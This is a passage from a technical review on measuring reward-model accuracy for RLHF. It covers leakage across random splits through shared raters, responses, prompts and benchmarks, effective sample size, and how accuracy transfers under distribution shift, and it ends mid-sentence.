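Geva and colleagues then moved all the questions written by five less productive workers into the test set, and did this for five different groups of workers. For every group, accuracy on OpenBookQA was lower than with random splits of the same size, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose about as often as it fell, and the average drop was about one point. Some of the OpenBookQA test sets had fewer than 50 questions, so the individual drops are imprecise, but five large drops out of five are unlikely to be due to chance.

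New workers might simply have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most productive workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each worker's questions from the test set into the training set, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had lacked examples of each worker's style. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has over 70 times as many examples as OpenBookQA and relies less on a few workers.

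A later experiment on written questions found no such drop. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 workers. They say they replicated Geva and colleagues' result, but their published figures don't show it. Over seven comparisons, accuracy averaged 87.5% whether they split the data by worker or at random. The choice of training workers seems to have mattered more. Accuracy averaged 85.1% when the model trained on questions from workers prone to shortcuts, such as copying phrases from the passage. Some of that difference may be due to the test questions, which also changed.

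*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger counter-evidence from five datasets, each with between 82 and 1,481 raters, who labelled texts they had not written. When BERT saw only the text, its accuracy on new raters was within 0.2 points of its accuracy on familiar raters in four of the five datasets. One of the four closely resembles preference data, because raters chose the funnier of two texts. Accuracy on that dataset was 54.3% for both new and familiar raters.

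The exception was sentiment, where accuracy fell from 47.1% to 43.9%. Part of that drop may come from a change of test set, since the first figure uses the dataset's original split and the second uses a new one. The drop could also be understated, because several people rated each text, so a split by rater can put the same text in both the training and test sets.

Deng and colleagues also gave BERT a learned representation of each rater and of that rater's past labels. This raised sentiment accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6% for familiar raters. For new raters, accuracy fell to 37.9%, which was worse than using the text alone. The pooled model was much less exposed to this drop because it had never learned individual tastes.

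Who wrote the text probably explains much of the difference between these results and the OpenBookQA drops. A model can pick up a rater's writing style only from text the rater wrote. In preference data, language models usually write the responses, so the main risk comes from prompts that raters write themselves. If a developer randomly assigns raters prompts written by other people, we should expect results closer to those of Deng and colleagues.

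### Pooled reward models

OpenAI tested how well InstructGPT's reward models predict the preferences of new raters. It divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the held-out group and using three random seeds. Accuracy was 69.6% (±0.9) for the held-out raters and 72.4% (±0.4) for raters in the training groups. The 2.8-point drop is about an eighth of the models' advantage over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

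The individual habits may account for less than that. The paper doesn't specify whether the 72.4% was measured on held-out pairs. If it includes training pairs, ordinary overfitting explains some of the drop. All five groups also belonged to the same team, so the experiment could not detect habits shared by the whole pool.

OpenAI hired a second set of raters from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This is reassuring about the finished policy, but it is a coarse test of the reward model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, so new raters could still prefer it by a wide margin even if the reward model had overfit considerably to the original raters' habits.

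More recent figures come from research on personalised reward models, which often includes a pooled Bradley–Terry model as a baseline. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one group of users, then tested them on new pairs from that group and from another. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner design. It divided 941 users from Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, into two halves, fitted a model to each half, and tested both models on held-out pairs from the second half.

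The reference model in the table is an existing reward model that the researchers did not train on either group. If its accuracy also drops, the new raters are probably harder to predict.

| Source | Data | Familiar raters | New raters | Drop | Reference model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT | 72.4% | 69.6% | 2.8 | Not reported |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.0 | −1.0 |
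| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | 64.0% | 61.0% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 63.2% | 64.3% | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 80.3% | 78.1% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment | 67.2% | 67.0% | 0.2 | Not needed (same test pairs) |

(The Reddit rows are for 100 training labels per rater.)

On Chatbot Arena, the pooled model lost 2.2 points and the reference model lost 3.4. The new users were apparently harder to predict, and there is no sign of leakage. With only 19 users in each group, though, a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

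The two LoRe rows deserve less weight. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so stray brackets and quotation marks revealed which response was rejected. When they fixed this and a related fault, the LoRe method's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59% in their tests. The code also took its reference scores from the wrong layer of the model. The published LoRe figures are well below 98%, so it isn't clear how much these faults affected them.

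The result from Community Alignment is the most convincing because both models were tested on the same pairs, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Training on the test users added only 0.2 points. In another experiment, Eldagla and colleagues fitted a model to 140 users and tested it on 60 others. It beat the existing reward model by 2.9 points, about the same as the 3.0-point gain for users in the training data. Adding adjustments for individual users did not help, even for users in the training data. The same method recovered strong individual preferences that the researchers had planted in the data, but it might have missed weaker ones.

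Eldagla and colleagues also tested a model fitted to a different dataset, PRISM. It scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for a model fitted to Community Alignment itself and 63.6% for the existing reward model. Replacing the whole dataset lowered the score by 10.7 points, compared with 0.2 points for replacing the raters within it. The prompts, responses and instructions changed along with the rater pool, so we can't tell how much of the larger drop is due to the pool's habits.

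These recent results may understate the risk for a typical commercial reward model. The pooled models in all three papers used fixed features from an existing reward model and trained only a small part on top, which limits how much they could memorise. Community Alignment also has hundreds of raters, which reduces the influence of any one rater's habits. A large model with all its weights trained on labels from a few dozen people, some of whom wrote the prompts, has more opportunity to learn its raters' habits. Of the results above, only InstructGPT's covers that case. Repeating the two-halves design with such a model would give a better estimate of the risk, and having a new pool of raters label the same pairs would help to measure the habits shared within the original pool.

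### How much do 2,000 labels from 20 raters tell us?

Having few raters also makes an accuracy figure less certain, even if nothing leaks. Suppose that m raters each label n test pairs, and that we score the reward model 1 or 0 on each. Let B be the variance of the model's accuracy from one rater to another, and W the average variance of the scores within a rater. If the raters are a random sample from the pool, the variance of the measured accuracy is

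$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)$$

More labels per rater reduce only the first term. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved a bound with the same structure on the gap between a model's average loss on a sample and its loss over the whole population. The bound approaches zero as the number of raters grows, but not if only the number of labels per rater grows. For a fixed total number of labels, it is tightest when every label comes from a separately drawn rater.

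We can turn the variance into an effective sample size, which is the number of independent labels that would give the same precision. Let ρ = B/(W + B), the correlation between the model's scores on two pairs from the same rater. Then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mn}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In the Reddit experiments, 20 raters contributed 100 training labels each. A test set built the same way would have 2,000 labels. If ρ is 0.02, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so the effective sample size is about 670. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

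At 70% accuracy, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the model's accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000, however many labels these 20 people add. Collecting the same 2,000 labels from 200 raters would give an effective sample size of about 1,690. The 0.02 is only an illustration, and a developer who records rater IDs can estimate the real value.

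This correction matters when the developer wants to predict the preferences of other people, which Barreto and colleagues call inter-user generalisation. If the aim is only to predict those 20 raters (intra-user generalisation), the variation between them adds no uncertainty, and the usual formula is adequate. The same random split can therefore give a precise estimate for the 20 raters and an imprecise one for other people.

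Rater-disjoint splits make the shortage of raters worse. If a developer has 40 raters and reserves eight for testing, a standard deviation of 6.5 points between raters produces a margin of error of about 4.5 points, even with unlimited labels from each. That is larger than the drop in the InstructGPT experiment. Rotating the groups, as OpenAI did, uses every rater for testing once and reduces the margin to roughly two points.

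### Why not separate both raters and pairs?

A strict test would use only raters and pairs that are absent from the training data. This means discarding many labels when several raters label each pair and each rater works across the whole dataset. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels and reserves 20% of raters and 20% of pairs for testing. Only 400 labels (4%) come from test raters judging test pairs, and 6,400 (64%) come from training raters judging training pairs. The other 3,200 mix a training rater with a test pair or the reverse, and the developer has to discard them to keep the two sets fully separate. Splitting both raters and pairs 50–50 would mean discarding half of all labels.

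This drawback disappears if every pair has one label and no prompt goes to two raters, because splitting the raters then also splits the pairs. But the test set then has both new raters and new pairs, so a drop in accuracy could mean that the new pairs were harder. Geva and colleagues needed an extra experiment to rule this out.

Developers can plan for this more easily before collecting the data. They can reserve some prompts and raters, and have the reserved raters label only the reserved prompts. If a few training raters also label those prompts, developers can compare accuracy for both groups on the same pairs without discarding any training labels.

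## What else leaks across a random split?

A random split can put the same responses and prompts on both sides, as well as the same raters. One response can appear in several preference pairs, and one prompt can have many responses. A public benchmark can also share prompts with the training data. Any of these overlaps can help a reward model match held-out labels without evaluating the responses. The measured effects range from none to more than 20 percentage points.

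### The same response on both sides

Suppose a rater ranks four responses to one prompt, from A (best) to D (worst). The ranking yields six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. A developer who splits the data by row treats these pairs as unrelated, so some can end up in the training set and others in the test set.

If AC is the only held-out pair, the training set still contains A's win over B and B's win over C. A model that memorises both choices has to score A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, so it will get the held-out pair right even if it has learned nothing about what makes a response good. The same applies to AD and BD. Pairs of neighbours in the ranking do not leak this way. If AB is the held-out pair, the training set shows A and B both beating C and D, which gives no reason to favour either.

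A model that only memorises would therefore get three of the six pairs right and guess on the other three, for an average accuracy of 75%. In a ranking of K responses, neighbours make up a share 2/K of all pairs, so the memorising model's accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

With nine responses, that is 89%. Real reward models memorise less thoroughly, and holding out several pairs from each ranking breaks some of the chains. But InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when OpenAI shuffled the pairs from its rankings.

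Kirin's study of small preference classifiers, known as probes, contains an extreme case. In the first version of the study, one probe's data included every pair twice, once as the preferred reply minus the rejected one and once with the signs reversed. Reversing the signs also reversed the probe's score, so a probe that had fitted one copy would automatically get the other right. The probe's accuracy was 84.5% when Kirin split the data by row, but only about 61% when the corrected version split it by pair.

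Let q be the share of test rows with a mirror image in training, f the probe's accuracy on its training rows, and a its accuracy on new pairs. The measured accuracy is then

$$qf + (1-q)a$$

A weak probe can look strong when many test rows have a mirror image in the training set. For illustration, suppose 80% of test rows do, and the probe gets 90% of its training rows and 60% of new pairs right. Its measured accuracy would be 84%.

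Leakage can also lower a score. Kirin's other probe classified individual replies as preferred or rejected. At first, the two replies in a pair were assigned to training or test independently, so 74% of test replies had their partner in the training set. The probe's accuracy was only 21.75%, far worse than guessing. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to associate the conversation with the training reply's label and give the test reply the same one. With a split by pair, its accuracy was 54.9%.

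Most preference datasets store each pair once, so a drop of more than 20 points is not a realistic estimate for an ordinary reward model.

### The same prompt or conversation

A prompt that appears in both the training and test sets can help the reward model even if no response is repeated. Suppose a training pair shows a rater preferring the answer "acute and scalene" to "obtuse" for a question about a triangle. If a test pair has two other responses that give the same two answers, the reward model can choose correctly from memory. Pairs from successive turns of one conversation share a topic and a user, so a preference the user showed at one turn may help predict the next choice.

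Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, found that 2,245 of 24,806 held-out pairs (about 9%) shared a prompt with their other data. They removed these pairs before comparing reward models.

The share of overlapping pairs limits how much they can inflate measured accuracy. If a reward model is 70% accurate on the other pairs, even perfect accuracy on the overlapping 9% would raise its overall accuracy by only 2.7 points. That is still enough to change how two similarly accurate models rank.

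### Benchmark prompts in the training data

Even a separate benchmark can share prompts with the training data. RewardBench, a widely used public test for reward models, draws its 2,985 comparisons from existing datasets. In 2024 its maintainers warned Skywork AI that about 5,000 prompts in the company's training data might overlap with the benchmark.

These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which the language model Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the prompts and the responses. The maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. If so, benchmark prompts can end up in a training set even when nobody copies them there.

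In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used the maintainers' script to search for runs of at least seven words that appeared in both sets. It flagged 5,402 prompts in Skywork's data, 2,394 in the Nectar dataset and 15,349 in Preference 700K, a large public collection. The Skywork team then removed the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained its two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters.

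| RewardBench category | 8B before | 8B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both averages rose after the overlap was removed, though they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the original scores. Liu and colleagues write that scores improved in every category except Chat, but their table shows this only for the smaller model. The larger model improved in Chat and fell in Chat Hard. Both falls are small. *RM-R1* (2025) lists 358 comparisons in Chat, so a drop of 1.1 points there is about four comparisons.

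The clean-up was also incomplete. Although it cut the number of flagged training prompts by 92%, the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460. But the scores barely changed when the team removed every remaining match and retrained again.

Overlap need not inflate a score. The audit matched only prompts, whereas a benchmark comparison also has two responses and a label. Training on the same prompt with different responses does not reveal which of the benchmark's responses should win. The training label might even favour qualities that the benchmark penalises, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this was true of many of the removed pairs. Some seven-word matches may also be common phrases.

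*RM-R1* reports that a stray token in Skywork's Magpie Ultra pairs reveals the label. A reward model could learn this shortcut in training, but the shortcut would not help on RewardBench. Removing the overlapping pairs also removed some of these Magpie Ultra pairs, which may have improved the training data enough to hide any drop in score from losing the overlap.

A better experiment would compare this clean-up with removing the same number of unflagged Magpie Ultra pairs. It would also report the change in score separately for benchmark prompts with and without a match. If the score fell only on the matched prompts, that would be good evidence that overlap had inflated it.

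Any such problem would affect many models, because developers reuse each other's work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had trained on very similar data.

### Leakage or harder test items?

A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar items doesn't prove leakage, since those items may be harder. One check is to test a model that was trained on none of the items. If its accuracy also drops on the same items, they are probably harder, because leakage can't explain that model's drop.

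In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on ForeCritic, a model that predicts which of two machine-learning programs will score higher. The labels came from running the programs, not from raters. The researchers kept identical pairs on the same side of the split, but a program could still appear in both training and test pairs.

ForeCritic was right on 79.4% of all 12,438 test pairs, but on only 71.5% of the 501 pairs in which neither program appeared in its training data. The model Lee and colleagues started from, before they trained it on any of these programs, also did worse on those 501 pairs, with 48.1% right compared with 54.5% on the full test set. Subtracting its 6.4-point drop from ForeCritic's 8.0-point drop leaves 1.6 points that could be due to leakage.

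This estimate is rough, with a margin of error of about 6 points on 501 pairs. The starting model's accuracy is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a model that mostly guesses will be right about half the time on both easy and hard pairs.

The larger groups tell us more. Lee and colleagues also report accuracy on the 5,996 pairs with at least one new program, which lets us calculate results for three separate groups:

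| Programs seen in training | Test pairs | Starting model | ForeCritic | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,442 | 54.9% | 81.5% | 26.6 |
| One | 5,495 | 54.6% | 77.7% | 23.1 |
| Neither | 501 | 48.1% | 71.5% | 23.4 |

Lee and colleagues are mostly right that the benefit of training does not depend on having seen the programs, but the gain was about 3.5 points larger when both programs were familiar. If we treat the pairs as independent, the margin of error on this difference is about 2.3 points, so familiarity probably helped a little. Familiarity would account for just under 2 points of the overall 79.4%. The rest of ForeCritic's advantage over its starting model also appears on pairs with new programs.

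### When related models write and judge

Leakage does not require any shared text. Many developers use language models to write responses, label preferences, or both. If a related model then judges the result, the score may partly reflect tendencies the two models share. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage. Their paper, *Preference Leakage*, considers three relationships between the model that generates the training data and the judge: they are the same model, one was developed from the other, or they belong to the same family.

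To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two public benchmarks.

The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, if each of two judges gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

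With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect isn't universal. It also weakened as the judge and generator became less closely related. The score was 8.9% with judges from the same series as the generators, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% with judges from older series of the same families.

Style seems to explain part of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later run with GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing the formatting had a similar effect.

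These experiments concern judges of trained policies, and most of the students learned from the large models' text. When students learned from preference labels instead, the score was only 5.2%. We therefore can't use the 23.6% figure to estimate how much preference leakage inflates a reward model's accuracy.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It compares NVIDIA's reward model, trained on human labels, with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, whose training data included GPT-4 labels. Skywork's model led by 0.8 to 2.2 points on three RewardBench subsets with human labels, and by 10.8 to 19.2 points on three with GPT-4 labels.

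Skywork's lead could plausibly come from learning GPT-4's preferences, but the models also differed in their base models and other training data. NVIDIA proposed this explanation to account for its own model falling behind. A cleaner test would be to have people relabel the GPT-4 subsets and see whether Skywork's lead shrank.

A random split cannot detect preference leakage when one model has labelled the whole dataset. The training and test labels then reflect the same model's tendencies, so a reward model's agreement with those tendencies counts as accuracy.

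### Splitting by group

The remedy for shared text is to split by the unit that generates the rows. All pairs from one prompt should go on the same side of the split, as should all prompts from one conversation. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits its data by context, such as the prompt or question. The same logic applies to pairs labeled by the same rater.

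One item can link many groups. In Lee and colleagues' data, a program can appear in several pairs, each with a different opponent. Keeping all linked pairs on the same side of the split could group together most of the programs for a task, so the developer might have to hold out whole tasks. All 26 tasks appeared in ForeCritic's training data, so even its 71.5% on new programs does not show how it would do on a new task.

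After splitting, developers should count the pairs, responses, prompts and conversations that appear on both sides. Kirin recommends checking that no pair crosses the split. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so it also helps to search for near-duplicates and read a sample of the matches to see whether they matter. If some overlap remains, reporting accuracy with and without the overlapping pairs shows how much the result depends on them.

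Taking a benchmark's prompts from a new source reduces the risk, as with the previously unseen prompts in RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues took the same precaution with training data, drawing general prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference from a different source to avoid overlap with its predecessor. Another safeguard is to exclude benchmarks that were public before the base models came out, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does with RewardBench and three others.

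None of these splits removes preference leakage, because the same judge would still have labeled both the training and test data. Removing it requires test labels from people or from an unrelated model.

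## Does accuracy carry over to new prompts and responses?

Even when the training and test sets share no raters, prompts or responses, their pairs still come from the same sources. Once the reward model is in use, people may ask different questions, the policy may produce different responses, and the developer may want responses judged by a different standard. Accuracy often falls as a result, and held-out accuracy gives little indication of how much.

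### What can change

The probability of drawing a particular labelled pair is a product of three factors:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here ℓ is the label. P(x) is the mix of prompts, and P(y₁, y₂ | x) is the mix of response pairs for a given prompt, which depends on which policies generate them. P(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂) is the probability that raters choose each response, which depends on their instructions and tastes. Distribution shift is a difference in any of these factors between the test set and actual use.

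The remedy depends on which factor has changed. A developer can often use the existing test set to correct for a new mix of prompts. New responses usually require new labels, and a new rule of judgement always requires them.

### A new mix of prompts

Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate on chat prompts and 55% accurate on code. On a test set with 90% chat and 10% code, its accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 77.5\%$$

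If 40% of prompts in use are chat and 60% are code, its accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 55\% = 65\%$$

The model's accuracy in each category is the same in both cases. To predict the 65% from the original test set, the developer can weight each pair by its category's share in use divided by its share in the test set. Code pairs get a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6, and chat pairs get 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. This requires no new labels, only an estimate of the mix in use, which the developer can get from logs of user prompts.

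Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a small share of the pairs gets most of the weight. If only 200 of 2,000 test pairs are code, the margin of error grows from about 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Labelling another 1,000 code pairs would bring it back to 1.8.

If the test set has no code at all, the developer can't reweight and would know only that overall accuracy lies between 32% and 92%, depending on how the model does on the untested 60% of prompts. Reweighting also assumes that accuracy within a category is the same in the test set as in use. If the code prompts in the test set ask for short functions and users bring long debugging sessions, the 55% may not apply. Finer categories help but leave fewer test pairs in each.

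A public benchmark may be a poor substitute for the developer's own prompts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse than accuracy on the policy's training prompts at predicting which reward model would train the better policy.

### New responses and new standards

In principle, reweighting works for changed responses too. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight each pair by how much likelier the new policy is than the old one to write both responses:

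$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+ \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{new}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+ \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Reweighting requires that the old policy could have written anything the new one writes. Language models technically meet this condition, because they give every possible text a probability above zero. But the weights vary enormously. If the new policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the old policy did, the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The weight for a pair of such responses is the product of their ratios, about 300 million, so a few pairs could determine the whole estimate.

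Ackermann and colleagues used these weights to retrain reward models, but had to flatten them by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair a million times more likely under the new policy then counts only 1.4% more than a pair that is equally likely under both. In a summarisation experiment judged by a larger reward model, their full method beat the reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for ordinary PPO. But the full method also changed PPO's penalty to measure drift from a more recent policy. That change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain, so the experiment isn't strong evidence that reweighting can correct for new responses. The method also requires the probability that the old policy would write each response, which developers rarely know for public datasets that mix responses from many models.

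Reweighting old labels cannot correct for a new standard of judgement, because the labels were made under the old one. Suppose the new standard reverses the label on 20% of pairs. A reward model with 80% accuracy could then have anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how many of those pairs it had right. If the reversals are independent of its mistakes, its accuracy falls to 68%.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected helpfulness and safety preferences under separate guidelines and trained one reward model mainly on each set. On pairs where annotators considered one response significantly more helpful, the helpfulness model was 80.7% accurate and the safety model 64.6%. Both models judged the same pairs, so differences in test difficulty can't explain the gap. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the safety annotators were also told to focus on adversarial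 prompts.

### From one preference dataset to another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one public dataset and tested them on others. They mainly studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. For reference, they also trained large models on each dataset's own labels. The tables give the accuracy of these reference models, averaged over three training runs. The first figure in each cell is for the model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and the second is for the one based on Qwen3 8B.

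| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 | 61.0 / 58.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 71.5 / 75.2 | 72.6 / 71.3 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
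| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

The fairest comparison is between models in the same column, because they are tested on the same pairs. The accuracy of the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 falls by just over 18 points when the test changes from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. But even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% on that test. Just under 7 points of the drop therefore reflect a harder test, and just under 12 reflect training on a different dataset.

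Le and colleagues call this second part the transfer gap. It averages 5.2 points over all 24 combinations of base model, training dataset and new test dataset, but the average is much larger for the helpfulness datasets (8.4 points) than for the harmlessness datasets (2.0 points).

HelpSteer3 has less than a sixth as many training pairs as Anthropic Helpful, which could weaken the models trained on it. But the Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful also falls just under 12 points short on HelpSteer3, so dataset size is unlikely to be the main cause.

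Some of the gaps are negative, meaning that training on data from the test set's source gave lower accuracy than training on data from elsewhere. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test set, models trained on RAIL beat models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by about 7 points. This could happen if PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels are noisier than its test labels.

Le and colleagues warn that prompts, responses and labelling rules all change together and that their experiments do not separate the effects, so we can't tell which kind of shift lowers accuracy. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 and 56. Anthropic's labels are simple choices by people, HelpSteer3's come from graded comparisons by several annotators, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings. A general preference for longer responses probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy,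 since the preferred response is longer in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets.

Their weak-to-strong experiments also show that choosing a model by held-out accuracy can mean picking the one that transfers worse. They trained several Llama models on HelpSteer3 with labels from a smaller model. The standard method reached 75.7% accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 data and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. A variant that encourages confident predictions reached 71.9% on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful.

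The two goals don't always conflict. Le and colleagues' own method penalizes moving the model's internal representations away from those of the original language model. It reached 77.6% on the held-out test, the best of the four methods they compared, and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, the second-best. With Qwen3 as the base model, however, it transferred to Anthropic Helpful less well than the standard method did.

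### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues came closer to separating the kinds of shift by comparing two types of reward model. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with an added layer that outputs a score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score comes from how much training has raised the probability of the response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

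Here π is the trained language model, π_ref is normally the same model before training, and β is a positive constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it produces a reward model of this kind.

The researchers trained both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For models trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, the reworded test was another set of mathematics problems, and the new subjects were chat and code.

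| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The two types of reward model are indistinguishable on RewardMATH's held-out pairs. On mathematics from another source, one is almost perfect and the other is close to chance. Both are close to chance on chat and code, so we can't tell from 97% held-out accuracy whether a reward model can judge other subjects.

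The weakness of implicit models follows from how they learn. Consider how one training step on a pair (y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of some other response ȳ. If only the added scoring layer learns, the change for an explicit model is approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

where h is the vector that represents a prompt and response inside the language model, η is the learning rate and g is a positive number. The inner product ⟨·,·⟩ is larger when two vectors point in similar directions. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar vector, so its score rises too, even if it shares no words with the original.

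For an implicit model, the change also depends on the exact words. The probabilities of the possible next words add up to one, so raising the probability of one word lowers that of its alternatives, including synonyms. The score of a paraphrase can therefore fall as the score of the original rises.

Razin and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a small experiment. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four expressions of agreement over four expressions of disagreement. Both types were perfectly accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, as we would expect if learning one way to agree made the others less likely.

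Of the tests here, the one with reworded UltraFeedback responses comes closest to changing the responses alone, since the prompts and labels stayed the same. The explicit models lost 8.7 points. Some of that loss may come from labels that no longer fit, because GPT-4.1's rewording could have removed flaws that had made a response worse.

The results for new subjects are harder to interpret. The implicit models trained on UltraFeedback were more accurate on mathematics and code than on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which suggests that the new pairs were easier for them. To estimate fairly how much accuracy is lost on new subjects, we would need to compare these models with one trained on those subjects, as in Le and colleagues' tables.

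### Do the training pairs cover the test?

A developer might want to predict transfer before collecting labels for a new test. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure called connectivity. Let f and g be any two scoring functions that the reward model could learn, and let Δf and Δg be the score gaps they give to a pair of responses. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

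$$\frac{E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{E_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \text{test}}\,(f - g)\big]}$$

The numerator measures how differently f and g judge the training pairs, and the denominator measures how differently they score the test responses. When connectivity is close to zero, two scoring functions can judge the training pairs in almost the same way but still disagree on the test responses.

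Suppose an old policy wrote responses A and B to a prompt, and a new policy wrote C and D. If raters compared only A with B and C with D, a reward model free to give each response any score could add 5 to both C and D without changing its training loss. This could reverse how it ranks A and C. Connectivity is zero because no comparison links the two pairs, and more labels on the same pairs would not change that. Comparing B with C would link them.

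Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy that holds with high probability when the model is able to represent the true scores:

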